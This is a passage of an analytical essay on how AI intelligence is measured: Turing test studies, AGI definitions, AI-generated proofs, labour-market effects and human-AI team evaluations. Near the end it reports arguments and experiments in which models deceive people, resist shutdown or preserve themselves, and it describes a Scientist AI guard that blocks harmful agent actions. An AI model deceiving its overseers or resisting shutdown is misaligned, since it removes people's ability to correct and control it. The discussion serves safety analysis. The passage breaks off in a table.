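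Both models were instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5's figure fell from 73% to 36%. The instructions gave the model little new knowledge and no new reasoning ability, so a measure of intelligence should have barely changed. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Even that may be too generous. A machine can't be more human than a real person, so the 73% reflects how well the model matched the interrogators' idea of a person.

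Some researchers deny that any machine has passed the Turing test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no time limit. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. But GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5, and it was told to answer in formal language, which probably made it easier to identify. A longer conversation evidently doesn't always expose the machine. Jones and Bergen also ran a 15-minute version of their test, using GPT-5 because its predecessor GPT-4.5 was no longer available, and interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games.

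Temtsin and colleagues measured Turing's baseline, which is how often a man pretending to be a woman fools the interrogator. Interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Jones and Bergen's simpler standard of 50% therefore seems a fair substitute.

A Finnish experiment shows how much the outcome depends on the judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They asked the model to write its own instructions for playing a human, so that their own skill at inventing a character would not affect the result. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

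In 23 rounds the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a player can pass as a member of a particular social group, and that the result depends partly on what the judges believe about AI. An earlier study of rock climbers gives French some support. The model in that study used climbers' slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear.

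Hayes and Ford had warned against experiments that count finding no difference as success, which psychology students learn early to avoid. A failure to find a difference may only mean that the experiment was too weak to detect one. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' final answers did not differ significantly from chance. With 36 games, the model could pass even if judges could identify the human nearly two times in three. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this weakness, because interrogators picked it as the human far more often than they picked the real people.

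These experiments show that a few minutes of typed conversation are no longer a reliable way to tell whether a stranger is a person. They show much less about intelligence, and Turing may not have expected them to show more. According to Communications of the ACM, his student Robin Gandy remembered the 1950 paper as propaganda for the new field of computing, which Turing wrote quickly and with enjoyment, rather than as a plan for a permanent test.

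### Whether people have general intelligence

A machine that matched people at everything would still be narrow if people are narrow themselves. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that people are narrow. They say evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, such as walking and recognising faces, and that people mistake these skills for generality because they can't see what lies outside them.

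Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player in history. Ordinary computers beat him easily, and programs that can do so are not especially hard to write. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They therefore consider it inconsistent to define a machine as "general" because it matches people, who are themselves specialists.

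Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that an earlier version of the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nobody claims that people excel at every possible task, he argues, but the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. With enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these. They doubt that the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, but even if it is, a person with a finite memory and lifespan can cope with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

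Dietrich and colleagues are right that Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. As they point out, a laptop can also compute anything computable within the limits of its resources, and nobody calls it an AGI. But their own appeal to tiny fractions can't show that one system is broader than another, because the fraction is tiny for every physical system. Consider a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs. Written out in full, it needs a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. No brain or computer could hold such a table, so a person, a chess program and any machine we ever build can each represent only a minute share of these rules. Nearly all of the rules also have no pattern, and nobody would want to learn them.

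The charge of inconsistency assumes that "general" means "unlimited", but people rarely use the word that way. A general hospital treats many conditions but not all of them, and a person is general in the same sense when compared with a chess engine. Carlsen's defeats show that people are weaker than programs at chess, but not that human ability is narrow. People also wrote the programs that beat him, and whether this counts as a human ability depends on whether a test allows tools.

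Goldfeder and colleagues expect some readers to dismiss this as a quarrel about a word. They respond that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because believing that human intelligence is general encourages researchers to try to mimic people. This worry is reasonable, and it supports their position better than the logical objection does.

### A goal defined by important tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, instead of testing it on a growing list of existing ones.

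The word "useful" is meant to exclude endless pointless tasks, such as memorising the patternless tables. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined it. They mention economic value and agreement in society as possible definitions and leave the choice to others. Either would make the measure depend on people again, because people decide what they will pay for and what they agree on.

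People can choose the tasks for an AI system without using human ability to measure how well it does them. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which people wanted for medicine and biology. Researchers judge its predictions against shapes measured in the laboratory, not against human scores.

The other half of the definition is harder to separate from human performance, because showing that a system exceeds humans at any human task requires measuring humans at those tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept human performance as a useful reference early in development but object to tying benchmarks to it, which doesn't fit easily with a goal that mentions exceeding humans. Speed of learning also needs more explanation than they give it. A system that has already practised twenty card games will pick up the next one faster than a system that has never seen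 a card, so learning time alone doesn't show which of them learns better.

### A definition without people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already tried to do without the human reference altogether in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express this as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

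Here π is the agent, which could be a person, a program or a worm, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. E is the set of all environments a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each additional bit, so simpler environments count more.

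Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a more complex one with K = 5. Their weights are 2⁻² = 1/4 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32. Agent A's expected reward is 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one. Agent B's expected rewards are 0.6 and 1.

- Agent A scores 0.8/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.206.
- Agent B scores 0.6/4 + 1/32, or about 0.181.

A comes out as more intelligent, although B is perfect in the complex environment and not far behind in the simple one.

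Nobody can calculate the real sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K for every environment. If somebody had such a program, they could use it to search through all environments in order and output the first one with a K above a million. The searching program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would produce an environment that no program shorter than a million bits can produce, which is a contradiction. Running all the short programs to see what they do would not help either, because some never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which.

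K also depends on the programming language. In a language that made the complex environment easy to describe, the values of K might be reversed. A would then score 0.8/32 + 0.2/4 = 0.075, and B would score 0.6/32 + 1/4, or about 0.269, which would reverse the ranking. The choice of language affects any K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a few bits can matter a great deal for the simple environments that dominate the sum. The definition doesn't refer to people, but a person still has to choose the language, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011 when they approximated the measure by testing agents on randomly generated short programs.

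Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition for another reason, calling it infeasible because an agent with finite resources can't do well in every computable environment. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of learning or search beats any other when their results are averaged over all possible problems. But that average weights every problem equally, unlike Legg and Hutter's sum. The definition also has no pass mark, so an agent that does badly in most environments just gets a low score.

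### Chollet's reply

François Chollet, whose theory of intelligence is the basis for the ARC-AGI games, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a usable test has to be tied to human knowledge and human tasks. He observes that developers can make a system excellent at a game by giving it enough practice data or built-in rules, even if it can't learn anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. A system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and experience to master tasks unlike those it has met.

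Under this definition, the card-playing system that had practised twenty games should get less credit for learning the next one quickly, because it brought more experience to it. To apply the definition, though, a tester has to know what each player knew at the start. Chollet's solution is to build tests that assume only Core Knowledge, as the ARC-AGI games do, and to give machines the same starting point as far as possible. He also holds that no system learns efficiently across all possible tasks, so a tester must choose a range. He thinks the human range is the only one in which people can recognise intelligence and judge how hard a task is.

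The argument about starting knowledge is convincing for any test that compares machines with people, but it is less clear that the tasks have to be human ones. A researcher could write puzzles about patterns in radio signals that no person can perceive and let a program check the answers. She could find out how difficult the puzzles were by giving them to several machines. People are a convenient way to calibrate a test, and perhaps the most informative, but not the only way. Goldfeder and colleagues adopt much of Chollet's emphasis on learning but, for a similar reason, reject his human benchmark.

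Chollet's formal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how hard a task is to generalise to, so nobody can compute it exactly either. His benchmarks use simpler substitutes, such as the number of moves in ARC-AGI-3.

### Two lists of ten abilities

Others accept people as the standard and try to specify the comparison precisely. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took a classification of human abilities from intelligence-testing research, divided it into ten areas and gave each area 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

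Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also list ten abilities. Eight are basic abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and *metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. Unlike this list, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues has separate entries for general knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing, and speed. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out because it depends partly on hardware, though they want testers to report it.

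The larger difference is that Hendrycks and colleagues add the results up, while DeepMind's profile keeps them separate. A machine with full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90%, which suggests near-human ability, but it would have to relearn its job every day. Burnell and colleagues also criticise earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own proposal has no results yet, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues have at least produced scores that others can dispute. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

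Both lists describe what people need in order to think. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human abilities may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have abilities people lack. A machine with an excellent substitute for human attention could therefore score poorly on attention even though this never affects its work. Legg, who defined intelligence in 2007 without mentioning people, co-wrote the DeepMind proposal. The two positions are compatible if the 2007 definition is an account of what intelligence is and the proposal is a way to test for it.

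Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses an "Economic Turing Test" instead of a list of abilities. It resembles Nilsson's employment test. An AI agent passes the test for a particular job if an employer who has seen its work would hire it without knowing that it is a machine. Mann sets the threshold at half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve.

| Source | What the machine has to do | Compared with whom |
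|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match human versatility and proficiency in ten areas | A well-educated adult |
| Burnell and colleagues | Rank high in each of ten abilities | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education |
| Mann | Get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money | Job applicants |
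| Chollet | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | People with the same starting knowledge |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Adapt to exceed humans at human tasks, and to other useful tasks | Not stated |
| Legg and Hutter | Earn rewards in computable environments | Nobody |

### Proofs that no person had found

For some tasks there is no human score to match. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month. The conjecture implies, on the usual assumptions, that for many optimisation problems no efficient program can improve even slightly on the standard approximations. Specialists had worked on it for years without proving it, so a human baseline would have been zero.

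OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. To use Lean, an author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from what the author has already proved. The rules are the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, so Lean checks whether the proof is correct, regardless of whether it resembles human reasoning.

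Some results can be checked without even a proof checker. By July 2026, someone had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify. The calculation gives the same result no matter who found the counterexample or how.

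Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the conjecture means. Experts also judge matters other than correctness, such as credit for earlier work. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. But the committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which the proof relied (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

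Correctness is also a narrower standard than intelligence. It applies only where a calculation or a formal rule can decide the matter, and no checker can certify that a legal brief is persuasive. A result is either correct or incorrect, so Lean would accept a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in the same way as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Mathematicians would call the first a great achievement largely because so many able people had tried and failed to find one. Human ability would therefore still be the measure of difficulty, even though it plays no part in checking the proof.

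Some results can be measured without reference to human ability. Aaronson also describes an AI-generated algorithm, published by OpenAI the same month, that multiplies two n-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Most experts had believed this was impossible. Anyone can compare the algorithm with earlier ones by counting steps, as engineers compare aircraft by range and load.

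## What human-like targets do to work and to safety

Human ability could be a sound measure of intelligence and still be a harmful goal, depending on what machines that match people do once they are in use. Critics have made two arguments that the goal is harmful. The first is that such machines will replace workers and weaken their bargaining position. The second is that a machine that pursues goals like a person is too dangerous to build, although one that only sees like a person may be safe.

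### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson distinguishes machines that substitute for workers from machines that augment them, by letting them do things they could not do before. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more closely a machine matches human abilities, the better it can substitute for workers.
2. Workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power, both over their pay and in politics.
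3. Researchers, firms and governments have stronger incentives to replace workers than to augment them, even where augmenting them would create more value.
4. A focus on human-like machines is therefore likely to concentrate wealth and power among the owners of the machines, and people without power will have no way to improve their position.

The claim that likeness to people produces substitution needs some qualification. A machine can replace people without resembling them. Almon Strowger's 19th-century switch connected telephone calls automatically but could not talk or listen. More than 200,000 Americans once worked as switch operators, and the job has almost disappeared. A machine can also match people at one task and leave the rest of the job untouched. Brynjolfsson himself notes that a radiologist has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient. In 2018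 he and two colleagues found that machine learning could do some of the work in most of 950 occupations, but could not do all of the work in any of them. Current systems can do much more, so that count is out of date. The claim is most convincing for a machine with a wide range of human abilities, which is what Nilsson's employment test requires.

Brynjolfsson bases the claim about bargaining power on who owns knowledge. An employer can't own what is in an employee's head, so it has to pay the employee and, to some extent, listen to them. Once a machine contains the same knowledge, the employer can own, copy and sell that knowledge. He accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely, but people's incomes would then depend on the decisions of whoever controlled the machines. He compares this to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers,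 but the winners mostly did not.

This argument is strong on pay but weaker on politics, because people have other sources of power than their labour. Pensioners have no work to withhold, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. Brynjolfsson answers that concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, which is plausible, but he supports it mainly with the example of trade.

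He describes several incentives to copy human abilities. A researcher who does so knows in advance that the task is possible. A manager who swaps a machine into an existing task doesn't have to reorganise the firm and can easily measure the savings. American tax law also favours machines over employees. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and employers paid payroll taxes as well. But these taxes favour every labour-saving machine, including conveyor belts, so they don't explain why anyone would prefer a human-like one.

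Brynjolfsson argues that augmenting workers creates more value than automating their work. As an example, he imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated all the work of his time. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. The example depends on the assumption that machines that replace people only do what people were already doing. That assumption looks weaker now that OpenAI's models have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, because they did a mathematician's work and produced a proof that no mathematician had found.

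### Whether benchmarks steer what gets built

Brynjolfsson does not want to slow technology down, but as a first step he would replace the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that exceed anything people could do alone. New benchmarks would help only if benchmarks influence what developers build, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that they do. A laboratory that tops a ranking gains prestige, citations and public trust, so its rivals design systems to compete on the same test.

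Developers tune their systems to particular tests. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the results for the company's Llama 4 models had been "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. ImageNet classifiers likewise learned which of several correct labels the annotators tended to choose. These cases show that benchmarks affect scores and the details of a system, but not that they determine whether a firm sells the system as a replacement for its customers' employees or as a tool for them. Branford and Kraft argue from examples and other people's research, and nobody has measured how AI would have developed under different benchmarks.

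Demand for automated work can also shape the benchmarks. OpenAI's charter made economically valuable work the goal years before the company released GDPval. If employers will pay for an automatic receptionist, developers have a reason to build one even if nobody publishes a receptionist test.

A test of an ability also does not show how people will use it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the tumour-detection software both assisted one radiologist and, for some mammograms, took the place of a second.

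### Replacing one worker's skill can help another

In *The Turing Transformation*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply to Brynjolfsson that a machine that takes over a rare skill can open a job to everyone who lacked only that skill. London taxi drivers traditionally study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps gave that knowledge to anybody with a phone, and companies such as Uber then let almost anyone with a car sell rides. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. Agrawal and colleagues put the number of Uber drivers at more than ten times that, but the taxi drivers' wages fell.

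Their mathematical model shows when the newcomers gain. Each unit of a service takes an hour of expert work and an hour of ordinary work. An expert can do both, producing one unit, which sells for 1, in two hours. Other workers can do only the ordinary part, so they work elsewhere. When AI takes over the expert part, any worker can spend both hours on the ordinary part.

Suppose two hours' work elsewhere pays 0.6, dividing the job between a worker and a machine wastes 30% of the output, and the AI costs 0.4 per unit. A worker with AI produces 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 units and pays 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 for the AI, which leaves 0.84. Workers without the expert skill gain, because they used to earn 0.6, but experts, who could earn as much as 1, lose. If every worker were an expert, nobody would gain from adopting the AI, and an employer could still threaten to adopt it to hold wages down. Agrawal and colleagues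 call this case a Turing Trap. They use the term Turing Transformation for the first case, in which workers without the expert skill gain.

The newcomers' gain depends on the price of the AI. If its owner charged about 0.57 per unit instead of 0.4, the worker would keep only 0.6, the same as elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI may have enough market power to do this, which is very close to what Brynjolfsson fears. Their reply therefore works best where several companies compete to sell the AI. The model also assumes that the price of the service stays fixed however much workers produce, but fares are likely to fall if ten times as many people offer rides.

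A study of a software-support call centre, which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, offers firmer evidence than the model. An AI system suggested what staff should say to customers. The least skilled and newest employees became much more productive, while the best hardly improved. The system had copied a human skill, and it narrowed the gap between workers. The result concerns productivity, though, and employers may or may not pass the gain on in wages.

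Agrawal and colleagues also point to technologies that did things people can't do and still increased inequality. Computers and the internet mostly helped well-educated people, while bookkeepers and clerks lost work. On this view, the effect on inequality depends on whose skills a machine replaces and whose it makes more valuable. The economists' advice keeps human ability as the target, since they suggest that engineers look for skills that earn a few people very high incomes and build machines that let many others benefit from those skills. Brynjolfsson partly agrees, writing that most technologies both replace and augment people and that the outcome depends on how firms use them.

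### Employment in 2026

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, employment figures should show it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees of American firms. They found no widespread job losses up to June 2026, but young workers had fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks it could affect. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

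Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or work on them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over. In occupations where they mainly worked with Claude, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This bears directly on the Turing Trap, because it is the pattern that Brynjolfsson's distinction between substitution and augmentation would predict.

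The three economists stress that these findings are descriptive and do not estimate what AI caused. Young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, but the gap halved to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for how many graduates each occupation employs. Something else that hurt young graduates might therefore explain part of the gap. Alternatively, AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment hides some of its effect. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' own summary, adds that the gap is smaller in national surveys and that some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI.

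French evidence is similar. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. In June, the French Treasury had judged that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment. Genre and Parpais report that about 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France earlier in the year expected a moderately negative effect over the next three years.

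Canadian studies give less reason to blame AI. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) of Statistics Canada found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They could not separate any effect of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic shifts and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, as CityNews reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people had more trouble getting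 work in highly exposed occupations, although workers in those occupations left or lost their jobs at about the same rate as workers elsewhere. But the Bank measured the change since 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared.

None of these studies can show whether human-like benchmarks cause substitution, because they compare occupations that all faced the same models, which developers had tested in the same ways. To isolate the effect of benchmarks, a researcher would need to compare how employers used similar AI products whose developers had pursued different benchmarks. Anthropic's data suggest that benchmarks have limited influence on how people use AI. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classification now counts 52% of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47% in 2025, although developers still mostly test models without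 people working alongside them.

### Scoring people and machines together

Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless want to change the benchmarks, as do Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. Both groups propose scoring a person and a machine on a task they do together, which Haupt and Brynjolfsson call a *centaur evaluation*. The tester has to specify who takes part, what training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result.

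The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, which introduces the project to a wider audience, expresses the pair's performance as

Y = f(K, L),

where K is the amount of computation the model may use and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the score of the person alone, and setting L to zero gives the score of the model alone. Suppose the person gets 50 tasks right out of 100, the model 70, and the two together 65. The model has raised the person's score by 15 points, but the person has lowered the model's by 5. A report that gave only the first comparison would make the partnership look like a success.

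The formula can also show what another minute of human time is worth. In chess, an extra minute is now worth almost nothing because a person can rarely improve on the engine's move. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations, so it doesn't yet have a figure for ordinary work.

Kulveit and colleagues would not give every model the same treatment. They propose three tiers:

- Standalone benchmarks, which are fast and cheap, would screen for basic abilities.
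- Tests with simulated users would help developers to improve how a system works with people.
- Tests with real participants would come before a system's release in settings where the outcome matters.

The proposed tests of a person working with a machine would measure three kinds of result. The first is how well the pair does the task, including how long it takes and how original the solutions are. The second is the effect on the person, such as what they learn, how hard they have to concentrate, whether they rely on the machine when they should, and whether they still feel in control. The third is the collaboration itself, such as how much effort goes into communicating and how well the pair recovers from a misunderstanding.

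For a first trial, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving programmers real bugs from open-source software to fix. Some would work alone, some with an AI system in real time, and some by passing work back and forth with it. The system would also work alone. The researchers would count the bugs fixed, the time taken and how often people rightly overruled the system. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after, to see whether the help had improved their own skills. A score for the system alone can't measure that improvement or the effect of dividing the work differently. In a study by Chen and Chan that Kulveit and colleagues cite, non-experts wrote better when a language model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when the model wrote the drafts for them.

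### The most accurate machine and the best team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) show in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that the most accurate machine is not necessarily the best partner, so standalone scores are not enough for choosing one. In their model, the machine gives an answer and a confidence level. The user accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough and otherwise solves the problem alone, which takes time. The machine's accuracy therefore matters only when the user relies on its answer.

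A less accurate machine can be the better partner if it saves the person more work. Suppose a team of one person and one machine gets a point for every correct answer but loses half a point whenever the person has to do the work. The person is always right and handles every case where the machine isn't confident. Machine A is right in 90 cases out of 100 but confident in only 60, while Machine B is right in only 85 but confident in 80. Both are always right when they are confident. The team with Machine A scores 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80, and the team with Machine B scores 80 + 20 × 0.5 = 90.

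The user should accept an answer when the machine's confidence is at least

c = a − λ / (1 + β),

where a is the person's own chance of being right, λ is the cost of doing the work and β is the penalty for a mistake. With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. A higher penalty raises it, so people should rely less on a machine that advises on surgery than on one that suggests films.

Bansal and colleagues then trained systems to maximise the team's *expected* score, calculated from the system's reported confidence. When their simpler model predicted deaths from hospital records, the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, and the model's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. But the simulated team's actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and actual scores fell on all four real-world datasets. On one set of credit records, the retrained system had low confidence in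 every prediction, which left all the work to the person.

The study therefore proves that the most accurate model does not always lead to the best team performance, but its training method did not produce better teams on real data. It also had no human participants and used a formula to represent a perfectly rational user. Kulveit and colleagues cite it as empirical evidence that people struggle to predict complex models, but it didn't test this.

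### Cost, and machines that work alone

Testing people is slow and expensive. In the trial that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, three of the four conditions involve programmers. If 50 people worked for eight hours in each of these conditions at $50 an hour, wages alone would come to $60,000 for one model, and the developer might release a successor before the researchers had analysed the results. People also vary in how well they work with AI, so a small sample could easily favour the wrong model.

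Kulveit and colleagues answer that laboratories could share platforms and participants, and use simulated people for early tests. They admit that simulations probably leave out much of people's tiredness, emotion and bias, which are among the main reasons for testing with people. Their better answer is that researchers already run tests with people when the stakes are high. For example, researchers compare what people can do with and without a model to judge whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon. The cost of such tests is reasonable for a few important decisions but would be too high for every new version of a model.

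Some machines will work without a human partner, so a team score would be the wrong test for them. A passenger in a driverless taxi needs to know how the car drives by itself. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and keep standalone tests for such systems, but add that people still share the road, supervise the fleet and write the rules. A mathematical proof that a program can check doesn't need a human partner either.

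A good team score wouldn't necessarily protect jobs. Suppose an AI tool lets each translator at an agency do twice as much work, and lower prices raise demand for the agency's translations by 50%. The agency then needs only 1.5 / 2 = 75% as many translators, even though the tool augments everyone who remains. If demand tripled instead, the agency would need 50% more translators than before. Team evaluations are useful for identifying tools that people work well with, but the effect on employment also depends on how much demand grows.

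### The case for a machine without goals

A pedestrian detector leaves the decision to brake to a driver or other software. It can do harm as part of a surveillance camera or a weapon, but it doesn't pursue a goal of its own. Agency adds the danger that a machine will do something nobody asked for. Someone can therefore object to copying human agency and still welcome machines that match human sight.

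Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues make this case in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), starting from how companies train agents. A model trained to imitate human writing also learns from people who deceive others and try to stay alive. A model rewarded for results or approval learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its designers wanted. Russell and Norvig's imaginary vacuum cleaner, which dumps dirt in order to pick it up again, has the same fault. An agent with almost any goal also has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. People can correct such faults in a weak agent, but perhaps not in one far more capable than they are.

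Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or acted to preserve themselves. Researchers often set up such experiments to provoke this behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it would. Still, if losing control would be irreversible, even a modest chance of it is a good reason to prefer another approach that offers most of the same benefits.

Their alternative is *Scientist AI*, a system that explains the world and doesn't act in it. One part proposes theories that could account for the data. A second part answers questions by weighing the theories:

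P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory), added up over the theories.

Suppose an engineer asks Scientist AI whether a crack in a bridge will spread this year. A theory with a probability of 0.7 gives a 10% chance, and another with a probability of 0.3 gives a 60% chance. The system would answer 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, or 25%. It has no human-like agency or lasting goals, and gains nothing by telling the engineer what she hopes to hear. It would treat a written statement as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would not imitate the writer.

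Bengio and colleagues also propose to use it as a guard for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If each of 10,000 actions carried an independent one in 10,000 risk of harm, the chance of at least one causing harm would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

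### Why people would still build agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only give advice would lose out to agents. A trading program that has to wait for a person's approval will be slower than one that trades by itself. Agents can also learn faster, because they can choose what to try next instead of waiting for data.

The point about speed explains why a firm would want agents, but it doesn't show that they are safe. If anything, it suggests that a company holding back alone would be at a disadvantage, and that rules would have to apply to its competitors too. The point about learning challenges Scientist AI more directly, since research is largely deciding what to try. The system could still recommend the experiment most likely to distinguish between two theories and leave people to carry it out. That would be slower. The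 added delay may be small in chemistry, where an experiment can take days anyway, but large in programming, where thousands of tests could run in the time it takes a person to approve one.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody can turn a system without goals into an agent. A short program could give Scientist AI a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, then query it for the probability that each action would achieve a given goal. The program would carry out the action with the highest probability, feed back the result and query again. The proposed guard already has to predict the consequences of actions, and a planner needs the same predictions. Little else is needed. Developers first trained language models to predict text, for example, and a harness now lets those models play unfamiliar games and repair software.

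Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on what people connect it to as well as how they trained it. This weakens Scientist AI as a protection against anyone who wants an agent and can obtain the model, but it is still a sensible protection against goals that arise by accident. Someone who builds an agent around the model knows what goal they gave it and can remove that goal, whereas a goal the model picked up in training may be hard even to find.

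### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face object to a narrower class of machines in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risk to people grows with the control that a user hands over, and they distinguish five levels of it. Here an assistant for a shop's emails illustrates each level:

| Level | What the model controls | What the email assistant might do |
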